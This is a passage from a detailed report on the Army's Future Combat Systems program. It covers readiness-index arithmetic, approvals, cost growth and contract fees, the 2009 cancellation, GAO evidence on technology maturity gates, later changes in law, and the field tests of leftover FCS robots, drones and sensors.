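Weak links pull the composite down to 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the average TRL divided by 9. Bringing all three components to TRL 9 without improving the links would raise the composite to only 0.66, about the same as the 0.65 it would reach if engineers perfected the links alone.

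The systems engineer Edouard Kujawski has pressed the main objection to the index, which is that TRLs and IRLs are ranks. A technology at TRL 6 is more mature than one at TRL 3, but it is not twice as mature, and the step from 5 to 6 may take much more work than the step from 2 to 3. The index multiplies these ranks as if they were measured quantities. The average TRL of 0.67 has the same problem, because adding ranks is valid only if every step is the same size.

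The error can change a decision. Suppose a manager can afford to raise either the radio from TRL 5 to 6 or the radio-vehicle link from IRL 3 to 4. The index gives a gain of 0.027 for the radio and 0.020 for the link, so the manager would choose the radio. Now suppose the step from IRL 3 to 4 is really twice as large as the numbering suggests, so level 4 should count as 5 points. The levels keep the same order, but the gain is now 0.029 for the radio and 0.040 for the link, so the manager would choose the link. The definitions of the levels don't show which numbering is right.

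The index can still be useful for following one system over time, but only while the list of links stays the same. In that case, if some ratings rise and none fall, the composite rises under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. If engineers in the example discovered that the vehicle and the software did need a direct link, and rated it IRL 1, the composite would drop from 0.44 to 0.35 although no equipment had changed. Program managers would then have a reason not to look for missing links.

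Managers can avoid the arithmetic by listing every link with its rating and focusing on the lowest, as GAO does with groups of technologies. They can also count the links that engineers have not yet defined. FCS needed about 500 interface control documents, which specify how one system connects to another. Engineers had finished 61 by late 2007, more than four years into full development, and expected to have 261 by the preliminary design review in 2009.

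## Why did the program keep passing its reviews, and what ended it?

Pentagon officials could have stopped FCS at Milestone B in 2003, but they approved it and planned no other full decision until 2013. Congress then ordered a go/no-go review for 2009. By March of that year the Army had spent about 60 percent of its FCS development money and had not finished a preliminary design. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ended the program a few months before the review. His main objection was that its vehicles did not suit the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

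### An approval three years early

The Army and DARPA originally planned to reach Milestone B in fiscal 2006. Their February 2000 agreement gave the early phase about six years and $916 million. Even on that schedule, DARPA's director, Frank Fernandez, called the program high-risk that summer and expected both technical and conceptual problems.

In September 2001, Army leaders considered a faster plan, with Milestone B in 2003 and the first unit equipped by 2008. RAND found that planning for the earlier date was already under way when the Army's chief scientist briefed the leaders on November 1 on whether the technologies could be ready in time. General Shinseki wanted a unit in the field by the end of the decade, and Army officials and contractor staff felt strong pressure to meet that goal. The new plan also halved the time for writing requirements, and the Army reached Milestone B without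 a technical analysis of most of them.

Before the program's approval, GAO warned that the Army planned to develop many systems and a network in less time than the Pentagon usually needs for one advanced system. GAO suggested splitting the program into smaller pieces, allowing more time, or demonstrating more of the technology first. The Pentagon's review board met on May 14, 2003, and the top acquisition official approved the program three days later.

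The Army was due to bring unfinished items to a follow-up meeting in November 2004. According to RAND, these included updated management plans and new coordinating bodies. GAO told a Senate subcommittee in June 2009 that the follow-up review never occurred, while RAND records one in June 2005 that dealt only with "administrative" updates. By either account, nobody reconsidered whether the technology was ready.

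Few of the people who could have objected had much influence. RAND found that the Army had too few analysts to affect senior leaders' decisions, and that its technical experts were either left out or ineffective before the program began. Army leaders had also promised a great deal to Congress and the public, which made it hard for program officials to relax requirements later. The independent teams that checked the maturity ratings relied on the program for their data. The defense secretary's office largely accepted the program as the Army defined it, and GAO found that the office did not actively oversee the program until about 2007.

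### Restructuring in place of review

In July 2004 the Army's new chief of staff, General Peter Schoomaker, and the Army secretary announced a major restructuring. The Army would restore all 18 systems and "spin out" finished pieces of FCS to existing brigades, so that troops in Iraq and Afghanistan would benefit sooner. The review board directed the change in November 2004, the month the follow-up to Milestone B was due. Many officials told RAND that the follow-up seemed unimportant next to the restructuring.

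The restructuring also reset the baseline for measuring the program's cost growth. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, the Pentagon must report to Congress when a program's unit cost rises too far above its approved baseline. The estimated cost of Future Combat Systems rose 55 percent, from $77.8 billion to $120.2 billion in 2003 dollars, but the increase did not count as a breach because the Pentagon approved a new baseline in November 2005.

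In January 2007 the Army cut the program back to 14 systems. Its acquisition chief, Claude Bolton, wrote that the cuts were "strictly budget driven" and did not reflect poor work by the contractors. He had some grounds for this, since Congress had reduced the program's funding for fiscal 2005 through 2007 and the Army was paying for two wars. But the program's schedule had also slipped again.

| Event | Plan in 2003 | Plan in 2005 | Plan in 2007 |
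|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design review | December 2004 | August 2008 | April 2009 |
| Critical design review | March 2006 | August 2010 | April 2011 |
| Production decision (Milestone C) | February 2008 | September 2012 | April 2013 |
| First units ready | December 2010 | December 2014 | August 2015 |

The preliminary design review, which checks whether a design is ready for detailed work, was 19 months away in May 2003 and still 16 months away at the end of 2007. RAND reports that the latest delays breached the Nunn-McCurdy limits, but officials never followed up because they were considering another restructuring in 2008 and cancelled the program in 2009.

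Changes in strategy made the program hard to judge. In 2008 the Army began considering a plan to build FCS in increments, which GAO counted as the program's fourth strategy. Technology work also ran from 2000 to 2013 on GAO's schedule chart, overlapping with ten years of development and two years of early production work. The Army could therefore hold a design review while the technologies in the design were still changing, and treat a missing result as work for a later phase.

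### What the program cost

The Army's estimate of the total cost rose from $92 billion at the start to $159 billion in 2009, according to GAO. RAND, which gives its figures in 2003 dollars, reports a smaller rise, from $77.8 billion to $113.2 billion after the 2007 cuts. Inflation probably explains much of the difference, because each restructuring delayed production. By 2007 the Army planned to buy its last brigade set in 2028, about 11 years later than it had planned in 2003.

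The Army defended most of this growth. Its program office attributed 90 to 95 percent of the 2005 increase to the Army's decisions to buy more. It attributed 32 percent of the increase in procurement costs to the restored systems, 32 percent to changes in how the brigade was organized, 19 percent to added capabilities and only 12 percent to revised estimates.

This defense explains the increase in 2005 better than what happened in 2007. The number of brigades stayed at 15 throughout, so the cost of buying each one's equipment rose from about $4 billion to about $6 billion in 2003 dollars. When the Army then dropped about a quarter of the systems, total cost fell by only 6 percent. The Army had decided to buy more of some remaining systems and to equip one brigade a year instead of 1.5, and the slower rate added cost.

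From the start, independent estimates of development costs by the Pentagon's cost analysis group and the Institute for Defense Analyses were higher than the Army's.

| Date | Estimator | Development cost (billions of 2003 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2003 | Pentagon cost analysis group | 24.8 |
| May 2003 | Army, at Milestone B | 18.1 |
| May 2006 | Pentagon cost analysis group | 32 to 44 |
| 2006 | Army, after restructuring | 26.4 |
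| 2007 | Institute for Defense Analyses | About 38 |

Pentagon officials allowed the Army to use its own lower cost estimates in its budget requests. The Army said it would drop capabilities if necessary to stay within its development budget. GAO replied that at some point the cuts would leave a force that was no longer good enough, and that no one had defined that point.

An FCS brigade would also have cost far more to equip than the heavy brigade it would replace, at $8 billion compared with $2.2 billion in 2008 dollars. The Army argued that common parts would make FCS cheaper to run. The program office estimated that an FCS brigade would cost 11 percent less to operate and support than a heavy one, but the Army's own cost office estimated that it would cost 21 percent more.

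In 2009, the Army was considering a request for about $19 billion on top of the $159 billion, and it expected the equipment for existing brigades to cost another $21 billion. Together these would have brought the total to about $200 billion. The $159 billion would have equipped only a third of the active force.

RAND estimates the final sum spent at around $14 billion, and GAO at $18 billion. GAO's figure fits its other data, because 61 percent of a $29 billion development budget is $17.7 billion. RAND does not break down its figure, which may use an earlier date or 2003 dollars.

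### Most of the fee before most of the proof

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government paid Boeing's costs plus a fee for profit. Agencies often use such contracts for research because nobody can set a fair price for work of unknown difficulty. The contractor promises its best effort but does not guarantee a working product. If FCS had fallen short, Boeing would still have recovered its costs and could have earned the full fee.

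The timing of the fee made this worse. Boeing could earn more than 80 percent of the $2.3 billion by the critical design review in 2011, before the individual prototypes and the whole system were due to be demonstrated. GAO had found that weapon programs typically exceed their development estimates by 28.3 percent, and that 19.7 points of that growth come after the critical design review. Boeing would therefore have earned most of its profit before problems usually show up in the costs.

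The Army made development work financially rewarding because it wanted an integrator that would focus on development instead of future production profits. But in 2007 the Army also made Boeing the prime contractor for the first production of FCS equipment, which gave the company a direct interest in production going ahead.

Because the Army and Boeing made many decisions together, the Army also had a stake in defending them. The Institute for Defense Analyses warned that the government could not expect contractors to put its interests ahead of their own finances. It recommended that the Army keep enough expertise to judge the program's progress for itself.

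In 2008 the Pentagon's top acquisition official concluded that the fixed part of the fee was too high and that contractors could collect most of the incentive part before showing that the systems worked together. He ordered different terms for any future FCS contracts. The record shows that the contract gave the government little leverage, but not that the contractor slowed the work or hid problems.

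### The review that Congress ordered

In 2006 GAO recommended a go/no-go decision after the preliminary design review, and Congress wrote one into law that year. The Pentagon had to review the program within 120 days of the design review and decide whether to continue, restructure or terminate it. In 2008 Congress amended the law to add four questions to the program review, for a total of ten. One was whether every critical technology had reached at least TRL 6. Others required evidence from demonstrations instead of simulations.

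In August 2008 the acquisition official gave the Army a separate list of 24 criteria. Many measured deliveries and completed events, while the law focused on results.

| Subject | What Congress asked | What the Pentagon's list required |
|---|---|---|
| The whole concept | Have actual demonstrations shown that it will work? | Completion of two experiments, an early user test and a first round of mission tests |
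| Network | Can it withstand attack, jamming and other interference? | Delivery of 12 vehicle radios and 40 smaller ones, working in an unclassified setting |
| Manned vehicles | How much less safe would crews be if the network degraded? | Five early cannon prototypes built, a working common chassis, and firing demonstrations of two other vehicles |

The Army could have met every requirement in the right-hand column without answering the questions beside them. The list included some stronger tests, such as TRL 6 for technologies needed to meet the minimum requirements, and schedules that matched those of the outside radio programs. But GAO pointed out that none of the testing and demonstration criteria addressed whether the FCS concept would work.

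One weakness of the law was that it required the defense secretary to answer the ten questions but did not say which answers should stop the program. Congress barred most production spending on FCS until the secretary submitted a report, but the ban would have ended on submission whatever the report concluded. The review would have forced officials to state their evidence publicly, but they could still have continued the program even if the evidence was lacking.

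### Production money before the tests

Congress would soon have faced a similar problem with the budget. The president submits each budget about eight months before the fiscal year begins, so the Army had to request production money well in advance. GAO compared the planned requests with the test schedule.

| Budget submitted | Production money to be requested | Evidence not yet available |
|---|---|---|
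| Early 2010 | $677.8 million | Most prototypes, and a stable design |
| Early 2011 | $2.2 billion | The critical design review, and proof that the network and concept worked |
| Early 2012 | $5.7 billion | The first large test of the network, planned for later that year |

Congress would have received requests totaling more than $50 billion by the production decision in 2013. In a 2008 report, GAO called the program's combination of late tests and early commitments "an untenable situation for decision makers."

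Congress had also added to the pressure. Beginning in fiscal 2003, it required the Army to field the FCS cannon early. The Army planned to build 18 early production vehicles for use only in training. Their armor, protection system and radios were immature, and none of the vehicles would have met the minimum requirements. GAO worried that once the factories were running, officials might start producing the other vehicles too early in order to avoid a gap in the work.

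The Pentagon agreed with all of GAO's 2009 recommendations but disputed some of the reasoning. GAO wanted certain tests done before the first, small production run. The Pentagon argued that they should be done before full production instead, when the Army would have factory-built vehicles to test. GAO replied that the Pentagon's own policy required tests of production-representative equipment before the first run.

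### How Gates ended it

Gates announced his decision on April 6, 2009, in a speech on the next year's defense budget. According to *SecDef Budget Statement* (2009), he would recommend cancelling the vehicle part of FCS, which the Pentagon expected to cost more than $87 billion, and starting a new vehicle program with competitive bidding. He kept the plan to equip existing brigades and asked the Army to speed it up.

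Gates gave several reasons. He saw "significant unanswered questions" about the vehicle design, and he thought trading armor for information ignored the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. The plan had no role for the mine-resistant trucks on which the Pentagon had just spent $25 billion. He also objected to the contractor's fee, and he wanted more confidence in the program's strategy, requirements and technology before continuing.

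Six weeks later, Gates made the argument about armor more strongly in written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Statement of Secretary of Defense Robert M. Gates* (2009). The designers had assumed that low weight, fuel efficiency and "near-total situational awareness" would make up for thinner armor. He believed that urban fighting and increasingly lethal ambushes had disproved that assumption.

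The Army held its overall preliminary design review in May, after Gates's speech. On June 23 the Pentagon's top acquisition official signed the memorandum that formally cancelled FCS. The review Congress had ordered was tentatively scheduled for July 30 and legally due by late September. GAO described Gates's recommendations as a "preemptive 'no-go' decision" for that review.

### What caused the failure?

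Immature technology delayed FCS and raised its cost, but it does not explain why Gates acted in 2009. By then, the Army rated the listed technologies closer to ready than ever before. If they had all reached that level in 2003, the Army might have fielded vehicles by 2010, but Gates could still have said that the vehicles had too little armor for Iraq.

The Army required that a C-130 be able to carry the vehicles, which ruled out heavy armor. Experts had warned against setting the vehicles' weight so close to the plane's maximum load. The vehicles grew from 19 to 29 tons, and the Army gave up on the C-130 as their main transport. The heavier vehicles still depended on an unproven network, but they had lost the ease of transport that had justified the risk.

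Roadside bombs and ambushes in Iraq and Afghanistan made that design problem a reason to cancel the program. Better information helps a crew avoid an enemy it can detect, but does little against a bomb it has not found. According to RAND, the wars showed that no intelligence then achievable could replace physical protection. The Army had considered irregular warfare early in the program, but it assumed a force built to win major battles would also do well in other kinds of war, and it was slow to revise that assumption.

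Cost probably mattered more than Gates acknowledged. He said he would have made virtually all of his decisions regardless of the budget. Yet he cited the vehicles' $87 billion price as the reason for needing more confidence in them, and cost had already led the Army to shrink the program in 2007.

The evidence for a political explanation is weaker. Gates had run the Pentagon for more than two years, and he said he received no direction from outside the department on individual programs. His own account of his motives is not conclusive, but he cut several other programs in the same speech, including a presidential helicopter and a satellite system, and the military's two most senior officers supported his recommendations. Politics also helped FCS survive for six years, because Army leaders backed it and Congress required early production of the cannon.

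These causes are connected because the Army committed to a design based on the C-130 and a new kind of network before properly testing either idea. The work then took so long that the war exposed the design's main weakness while the vehicles were still in development.

### What a strict gate could have prevented

A gate that required TRL 6 for every critical technology would have stopped FCS in May 2003 and, at the pace the technology actually advanced, held it until at least 2009. Even if the technology had matured on the original schedule, in fiscal 2006, officials could have considered about three years of fighting in Iraq before they committed to a lightly armored vehicle, though no one designing a maturity gate in 2003 would have had that benefit in mind.

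The Army and DARPA had budgeted about $0.9 billion for the first phase, and the Army planned roughly $3 billion more for maturing FCS technologies. If six years of technology work had cost about $4 billion, the gate would have saved $10 billion to $14 billion of the money spent, as a rough upper limit. The true figure would be lower, because some development spending also helped mature the technology and produced equipment that the Army kept.

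A gate based on TRLs alone would have missed the undersized vehicle battery and the difficulty of connecting a whole brigade. It also would not have revealed that the C-130 limit was a poor requirement.

The Army's best argument against a strict gate is that FCS had to be developed as a whole, because the vehicles and the network depended on each other. GAO accepted part of this argument. It praised the Army for designing a network deliberately instead of connecting finished systems afterwards, and wrote that the program's difficulties were not necessarily avoidable. RAND also judged the Army's intent largely correct.

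GAO proposed making the vehicles less dependent on the network. The Army could build vehicles that protected their crews without it and add network capabilities as they became available. Each part could then pass a gate on its own evidence. The Army would have had to accept heavier vehicles or a less ambitious goal for moving them by air.

Any gate would also have needed officials willing to enforce it. Pentagon policy in 2003 already called for mature technology at Milestone B, but the acquisition official approved FCS anyway. In December 2009, six months after the cancellation, the Pentagon approved a first production run of FCS equipment for existing brigades. It had acknowledged that the equipment was immature, unreliable and not performing as required, but it wanted to get new capabilities to combat units quickly. This time it attached restrictions, including reviews of the Army's progress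 in fixing the problems.

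## Do weapon programs that wait for mature technology do better?

Weapon programs that waited for mature technology did better in GAO's main comparison. Development costs rose by an average of 4.8 percent in programs that began with mature technology and by 34.9 percent in programs that did not. But the mature group probably contained only about three programs, and programs that wait may differ from the others in ways that also keep costs down.

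### Where the figures come from

GAO published the comparison in March 2006, in an assessment of 52 weapon systems. GAO compared each program's first full estimate of research and development costs, usually made at Milestone B, with the latest estimate available in January 2006, after adjusting for inflation. It classed a program as mature only if all its critical technologies had reached TRL 7 when development began, with the usual exception for satellites.

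Only three of the 30 programs whose starting maturity GAO had on record, or 10 percent, met this standard. GAO did not publish the number of programs behind each average, but if the mature group had three members, one bad result could have reversed the finding. In a separate analysis of 21 programs, the largest increase in development costs was 129 percent, for the V-22 aircraft. If costs had grown that much for one of three equally large programs and by an average of 4.8 percent for the other two, the group's average would have been 46 percent.

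The averages also give expensive programs more weight. In 2006 the Joint Strike Fighter aircraft and FCS together accounted for 53 percent of the projected cost of the 26 programs that GAO could follow from the start of development. Both had begun with immature technology, so much of the 34.9 percent may be due to them. GAO published both weighted and simple averages for growth in the cost of each unit bought. The weighted averages were under 1 percent for programs that started with mature technology and nearly 27 percent for the rest. The simple averages were 2.8 and 19.8 percent, so the mature programs still did better, but by a smaller margin.

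After the Pentagon objected, GAO repeated the calculation with the Pentagon's own standard of TRL 6.

| Standard at the start of development | Programs that met it | Average growth in development cost, programs that met it | Average growth, programs that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 7 (GAO) | 10% | 4.8% | 34.9% |
| TRL 6 (Pentagon) | 23% | 18.8% | 34.6% |

GAO concluded that using the Pentagon's lower standard, TRL 6, hurt programs, and its figures imply that meeting only that standard did not reduce cost growth at all. Programs that missed TRL 7, whether or not they reached TRL 6, averaged 34.9 percent cost growth, while those that also missed TRL 6 averaged 34.6 percent. If GAO used the same programs and weights for both averages, the programs that reached TRL 6 but not TRL 7 must have averaged slightly more than 34.9 percent. However, only about four programs were in that group and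 only three reached TRL 7, which is too few to prove that TRL 6 is useless or that TRL 7 works.

GAO found nearly the same gap a year later. Programs that began with mature technology had grown by 2.6 percent and the others by 32.3 percent. The share of systems with mature technology at the start had risen to 16 percent. Because weapon programs last for many years, the annual assessments cover many of the same ones, so the 2007 result adds little independent evidence.

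### What else could explain the gap

Ambitious programs are likely to have both immature technology and high cost growth. A team building a new kind of vehicle has more to invent than a team fitting a new radar to an old aircraft, and its design, testing and manufacturing are also harder. If the programs that began with mature technology were mostly modest projects, their cost growth might have been low even without a gate. GAO did not adjust the comparison for the difficulty of the programs.

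This objection matters less to someone designing a gate than to someone studying causes. A gate would push managers to drop or postpone the most ambitious parts of a project, and that alone might make costs more predictable. But that benefit would come from attempting less, and the Pentagon would have to decide whether it was worth the lost capability.

Cost growth also depends on how honest the first estimate was. If two programs each spend $1.2 billion on development, one that estimated $1.15 billion has cost growth of 4 percent, while one that estimated $900 million has cost growth of 33 percent. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (2000), a statement to Congress, describes incentives in the military's buying process to start programs too early and to understate their costs and risks. Officials who do one may well do the other, which would link immature technology to cost growth even if the technology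 caused no problems. Waiting might still help, since mature technology gives outsiders more evidence with which to challenge a low estimate.

The maturity ratings are another weakness. GAO sent each program office a questionnaire, and in most cases it did not check the office's choice of critical technologies or the levels it reported. It also acknowledged that it could not always reconstruct how mature a technology had been years earlier. An official answering long after development began would know which technologies had caused trouble and might remember those as immature, which would exaggerate the link. Overly optimistic ratings, like those the FCS office gave in its 2009 disagreements with reviewers, would understate the link by putting programs with immature technology in the mature group and raising its average.

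The eventual gap in cost growth may have been wider than 34.9 percent versus 4.8 percent, which would strengthen GAO's conclusion. GAO had found that most cost growth comes after the critical design review. In 2006, 16 programs in its assessment had started development but not yet reached that review. All 16 had begun with immature technology, so their costs probably had further to rise.

But the timing of cost growth is not enough to identify its cause, because costs rise at about the same stage whether a technology fails in a late test or two sound technologies do not work together. FCS had both kinds of problems, and a higher TRL at the start would have prevented only some of them.

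### A later test favored TRL 6

GAO returned to the question with statistics in 2018. Its analysts took 15 programs that had reached production and checked whether each had followed eight recommended practices. In 2019 they added two more programs. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) reports that programs following at least one of three particular practices had significantly lower growth in cost and schedule:

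- demonstrating all critical technologies in a relevant environment, very close to final form, before development starts (TRL 6)
- completing a preliminary design review before development starts
- releasing at least 90 percent of the design drawings by the critical design review

The eight practices also included demonstrating every technology in a realistic environment (TRL 7), but that practice was not one of the three. By contrast, the 2006 figures showed savings at TRL 7 and none at TRL 6. The samples are too small to settle which level matters, but they give some support to the broader idea that programs do better when more is known before they start.

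If none of the eight practices made any difference, and the tests were independent and used the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be 34 percent. The chance of three or more would be under 1 percent, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. A more serious problem is that the effects of the practices are hard to separate. A team that finishes a design review early probably has mature technology and complete drawings too, and 17 programs are too few to show which of these helped.

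Good management in general could also explain the result. In the same 2018 assessment, GAO reported that programs with plans to promote competition for contracts had lowered their total cost estimates. The same careful managers may seek competition, mature their technology and write realistic estimates. GAO called its statistical work exploratory and, in a later assessment, described the link between the practices and the results as a correlation.

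All of these comparisons come from GAO, which has focused on proving technology before product development since the late 1990s, so it was testing its own advice. The figures may still be right, and GAO published enough detail for others to criticize them. An outside study that matched programs by difficulty and rated their technology from documents written at the time would be better evidence than more annual averages.

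### What waiting costs

GAO's comparisons measure how far a program's cost and schedule differ from its own estimate, not how soon soldiers get the equipment or what it costs in total. Money and years spent on a technology before the first full estimate don't count as growth.

In a made-up example, one program starts development immediately, expects it to take eight years and takes 11, so its schedule grows by 38 percent. Another spends five years maturing its technology, then expects development to take seven years and finishes on time. Its schedule hasn't grown, but its equipment arrives a year later than the first program's. The second program's predictable schedule helps Congress plan its budgets, but a commander waiting for the equipment might prefer the first program.

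A long wait can also make a design obsolete. The Pentagon's costliest weapon programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). A program that limits itself to electronics that are mature enough before development starts may deliver parts that are more than a decade old. It can plan to replace them, but then it needs a design that allows replacement and a way to approve parts that were immature when the program began.

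A strict gate may also discourage invention, because the easiest way to pass is to choose technology that already works or to define the project so that the difficult parts are no longer critical. A gate at TRL 7 also creates the problem the Army faced in 2003, when it had no vehicles in which to test the parts.

In 2006, GAO argued for the commercial practice of maturing technology separately from the product. Customers may not get the best possible version at first, but GAO argued that they get a useful one sooner and at a more predictable cost. This works only if someone funds the research without a weapon program to justify it, and also funds a prototype vehicle for testing the results.

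Assessments take time and money. GAO reported in its 2020 readiness guide that some agencies had played them down or questioned their value. Some of the experts it consulted worried that applying the full set of practices to frequent internal reviews would be so slow and costly that managers would stop doing them. GAO responded by letting teams simplify those reviews.

### Smaller steps instead of one large gate

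GAO now recommends iterative development, in which a team designs, tests and delivers a product in repeated short cycles. The team starts with a minimum viable product, the smallest set of capabilities that users would find useful, and adds to it in later versions. GAO contrasts this with the traditional linear method, in which officials fix all the requirements at the start and measure the program against a single baseline for cost, schedule and performance. In an iterative program, the requirements change as the team learns what works, and managers repeatedly review whether the results justify more investment.

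GAO still wants mature technology before development begins. If an immature technology would delay delivery, the team should take it out of the current version and develop it separately for a later one. The maturity gate then applies to a smaller product, so less work waits for the slowest technology. In 2009 GAO gave the Army similar advice on FCS, saying that delivery in stages was generally preferable and that each stage should be justified without relying on later ones.

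Iteration suits some products better than others. A team can replace software or a sensor in a later version more easily than it can change the weight of an armored vehicle, and FCS needed a working network before its light vehicles made sense. The minimum viable product for such a system may be large and difficult to build.

GAO's evidence for iteration also has a weakness, because it comes from 14 companies that GAO chose partly for their awards, reputation for innovation and record of financial success. Companies that worked in short cycles and failed would not be in that sample, so it cannot show how often the method works. The Pentagon also has little experience with iteration. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) urged leaders to build these practices into new programs from their earliest stages, but in 2026 few programs reported that they had even started developing a minimum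 viable product.

### How the law changed

When FCS began in 2003, Pentagon policy called for mature technology at Milestone B. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2006 and has since rewritten it several times. The U.S. Code lists the changes up to December 2024.

| Date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| January 2006 | Required the approving official to certify, before Milestone B, a demonstration of the technology in a relevant environment |
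| May 2009 | Required the official to rely on an independent review by the Pentagon's director of defense research and engineering |
| December 2016 | Replaced the research office's review with a technical risk assessment under another section of the law |
| December 2024 | Replaced the certification with a list of factors that the official must consider |
| December 2025 | Removed one factor, about the council that reviews military requirements, and kept the one about technology |

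The 2009 law, which Congress passed a month before the Pentagon formally cancelled FCS, was the strictest version. To meet critical national security objectives, an official could still waive the requirement, but had to give Congress the reasons in writing. From then until the program met the requirement, the Pentagon's budget documents had to state prominently that it had not. The official could not delegate the certification or the waiver.

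Congress removed all of this in December 2024 and made the same change to the earlier decision called Milestone A. PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces the current text, which requires the official to confirm before approving a program that "the following factors were considered." The second of the 14 factors is a demonstration of the technology in a relevant environment. On a plain reading, an official could find that no one had demonstrated the technology and approve the program anyway.

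The official must still ensure that there is enough information to justify full development. Within 15 days of the approval, the official must also send Congress a signed record of the decision, and the defense committees can ask for the reasoning and documents behind it. If the facts later change, the program manager must report the change, and the official may withdraw the approval.

For a program like FCS, the 2009 law would have required a reminder of the missing evidence in each year's budget documents. Under the present law, the official would only have to record that they had considered the problem, and Congress might not find out unless a committee asked.

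The notes in the U.S. Code give no reason for the 2024 change. The most likely motive is speed, because the new version removes a formal certification and its waiver process. Later decisions also favored speed. In April 2025 a presidential order called for faster and more flexible weapons buying, and the December 2025 law directed the defense secretary to ensure that the system provides equipment "expeditiously." But both came after the change, so they are only indirect evidence of what Congress wanted in 2024.

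It is also hard to tell whether the stricter law worked. GAO reported in 2019 that programs begun after major reforms took effect in 2010 were showing cost growth, which they had not shown in earlier years. Costs tend to rise late in a program, so the good early record may have reflected the programs' age more than the reforms. A rule also has little effect if officials do not enforce it. In April 2006, GAO found that changes to Pentagon policy over the previous five years had not ended cost and schedule problems, and that officials were not enforcing the process the policy described.

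### The latest assessment

GAO's July 2026 assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs. The Pentagon expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion on them. The average time to deliver a first capability rose again, and GAO expects it to keep rising because several programs have postponed interim milestones without changing their delivery dates.

Some programs now initially avoid Milestone B by using the faster middle tier of acquisition, which allows five years to build a prototype or field equipment. Pentagon policy does not clearly require mature technology on this route. Of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technology, and Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports that some were below TRL 3, the level for proof of concept. Immature technology is a particular problem for these programs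 because five years leaves little time to develop it.

In its November 2025 strategy for faster buying, the Pentagon calls for plans to mature the technology in these programs and for officials to use those plans in oversight. It also suggests that readiness assessments could cover only integration while a program is building prototypes. That would address a gap in the FCS assessments, which rated technologies one at a time, but it could leave the individual technologies unexamined. GAO recommended that the Pentagon require fast programs either to start with mature technology or to develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

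## How have later military robot programs fared?

After cancelling FCS in 2009, the Pentagon tried three other ways of buying robots and drones. The Army put leftover FCS equipment into production for infantry brigades, then dropped most of it by 2011 after soldiers tested it. It later built prototypes of a Robotic Combat Vehicle but stopped in 2025, before production. In 2023, the Pentagon started a third program, Replicator, to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it delivered hundreds.

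### FCS equipment for infantry brigades

The Army planned to equip nine infantry brigades with six items that did not need the cancelled vehicles. GAO estimated the cost of developing and producing the items at about $3.5 billion.

- **SUGV**, the small ground robot
- **Class I drone**, which a platoon would use for scouting
- **Tactical sensors**, which soldiers would place around a base to detect intruders
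- **Urban sensors**, which soldiers would leave behind in buildings and tunnels they had cleared
- **Missile launcher**, a container of 15 guided missiles
- **Network kit**, a set of radios and a computer on a truck, for collecting images from the other equipment and passing them to headquarters

In August and September 2009, a company of soldiers used the equipment in four 96-hour exercises at Fort Bliss, Texas. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office judges how weapons perform in realistic use, concluded in *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT)* that none of the systems was ready for combat. The Army required the drone to average 23 hours between system aborts (failures that make the equipment unusable), but it averaged 1.5. The soldiers also had to use mostly prototype or substitute radios.

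That December the Pentagon's top acquisition official nevertheless approved production for one brigade. GAO again objected to producing equipment before testing factory-built versions, and added that nobody had designated any of the systems as urgent. The official ordered further tests, including a comparison of units with and without the equipment, but set no minimum standard for buying more. The approval left out the missile launcher because, DOT&E reported, the program had postponed its production decision to April 2010 to fix faults found in early flights.

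The Army spent the next months fixing the failures and then tested the equipment twice more. Government and contractor staff ran a developmental test in July 2010, and a battalion of soldiers used the equipment in three 96-hour exercises in September. DOT&E reported the average hours between system aborts in each test:

| Equipment | Required | July, developmental test | September, soldiers' test | Usefulness to the soldiers |
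|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUGV | 42 | 339 | 178 | Useful in a range of missions |
| Class I drone | 23 | 107 | 3.1 | Limited |
| Tactical sensors | 127 | 595 | 308 | Little |
| Urban sensors | 105 | 503 | 157 | Little |
| Network kit | 112 | Below requirement | 79 | None demonstrated |

Every system with a figure from both tests was less reliable when soldiers used it. The averages for the SUGV and the tactical sensors fell by about half, but the drone's fell by a factor of 34. With its July figure, the drone would have passed a gate based on system aborts.

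One problem was that the drone had no fuel gauge, so operators had to estimate its fuel and enter the number by hand. DOT&E linked four crashes to fueling. The Army had intended the soldiers to carry the drone on their backs, but they never did because it was heavy and bulky. The Army had allowed up to 56 pounds for each of the drone's two packs.

The sensors met their reliability requirements but were of little use. DOT&E's *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT) Unattended Ground Sensors (UGS)* describes images that were often too dark or blurry to use. The sensors were also heavy, hard to hide and slow to set up.

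The network kit took between 25 minutes and 10 hours to start. Its voice radio was unreliable, so unit leaders went back to their older radios. The soldiers' equipment collected about 4,000 images, but the kits forwarded only five to higher headquarters, according to DOT&E. The SUGV was useful mainly because soldiers could operate it without the network. They sent only one of its images to a network kit during the test, DOT&E reported.

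### What the Army dropped

The Pentagon cancelled the missile launcher first, in May 2010, as not cost-effective after spending more than $1 billion, according to Defense One's *Embattled missile program meets its demise* (2010). A month earlier, a senior test official had told a Senate subcommittee that the launcher's missile was 61 percent reliable, against a requirement of 85 percent.

The Army announced in February 2011 that it would also drop the drone and both kinds of sensor (Department of Defense, *Early-Infantry Brigade Combat Team Program Decisions Announced*, 2011). The Pentagon approved two more brigade sets of the SUGV and one more of the network kit. GAO questioned the purchase of more network kits. Each kit cost almost $800,000, and the Army already had 81 in production but had used only about 15 in the 2010 test.

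Engineers then fixed the kit's worst faults. In a June 2011 test it averaged 890 hours between system aborts, nearly eight times the requirement. Yet DOT&E found that it had little effect on the battalion's ability to carry out its missions. Most of the kits were with platoons, where they had little or no value and sometimes got in the way. The test also didn't show whether the kits could form a mobile network, because they mostly stayed in place and relied on fixed relay towers. The Army decided not to buy the second set, and in October the Pentagon cancelled the radio the kit depended on.

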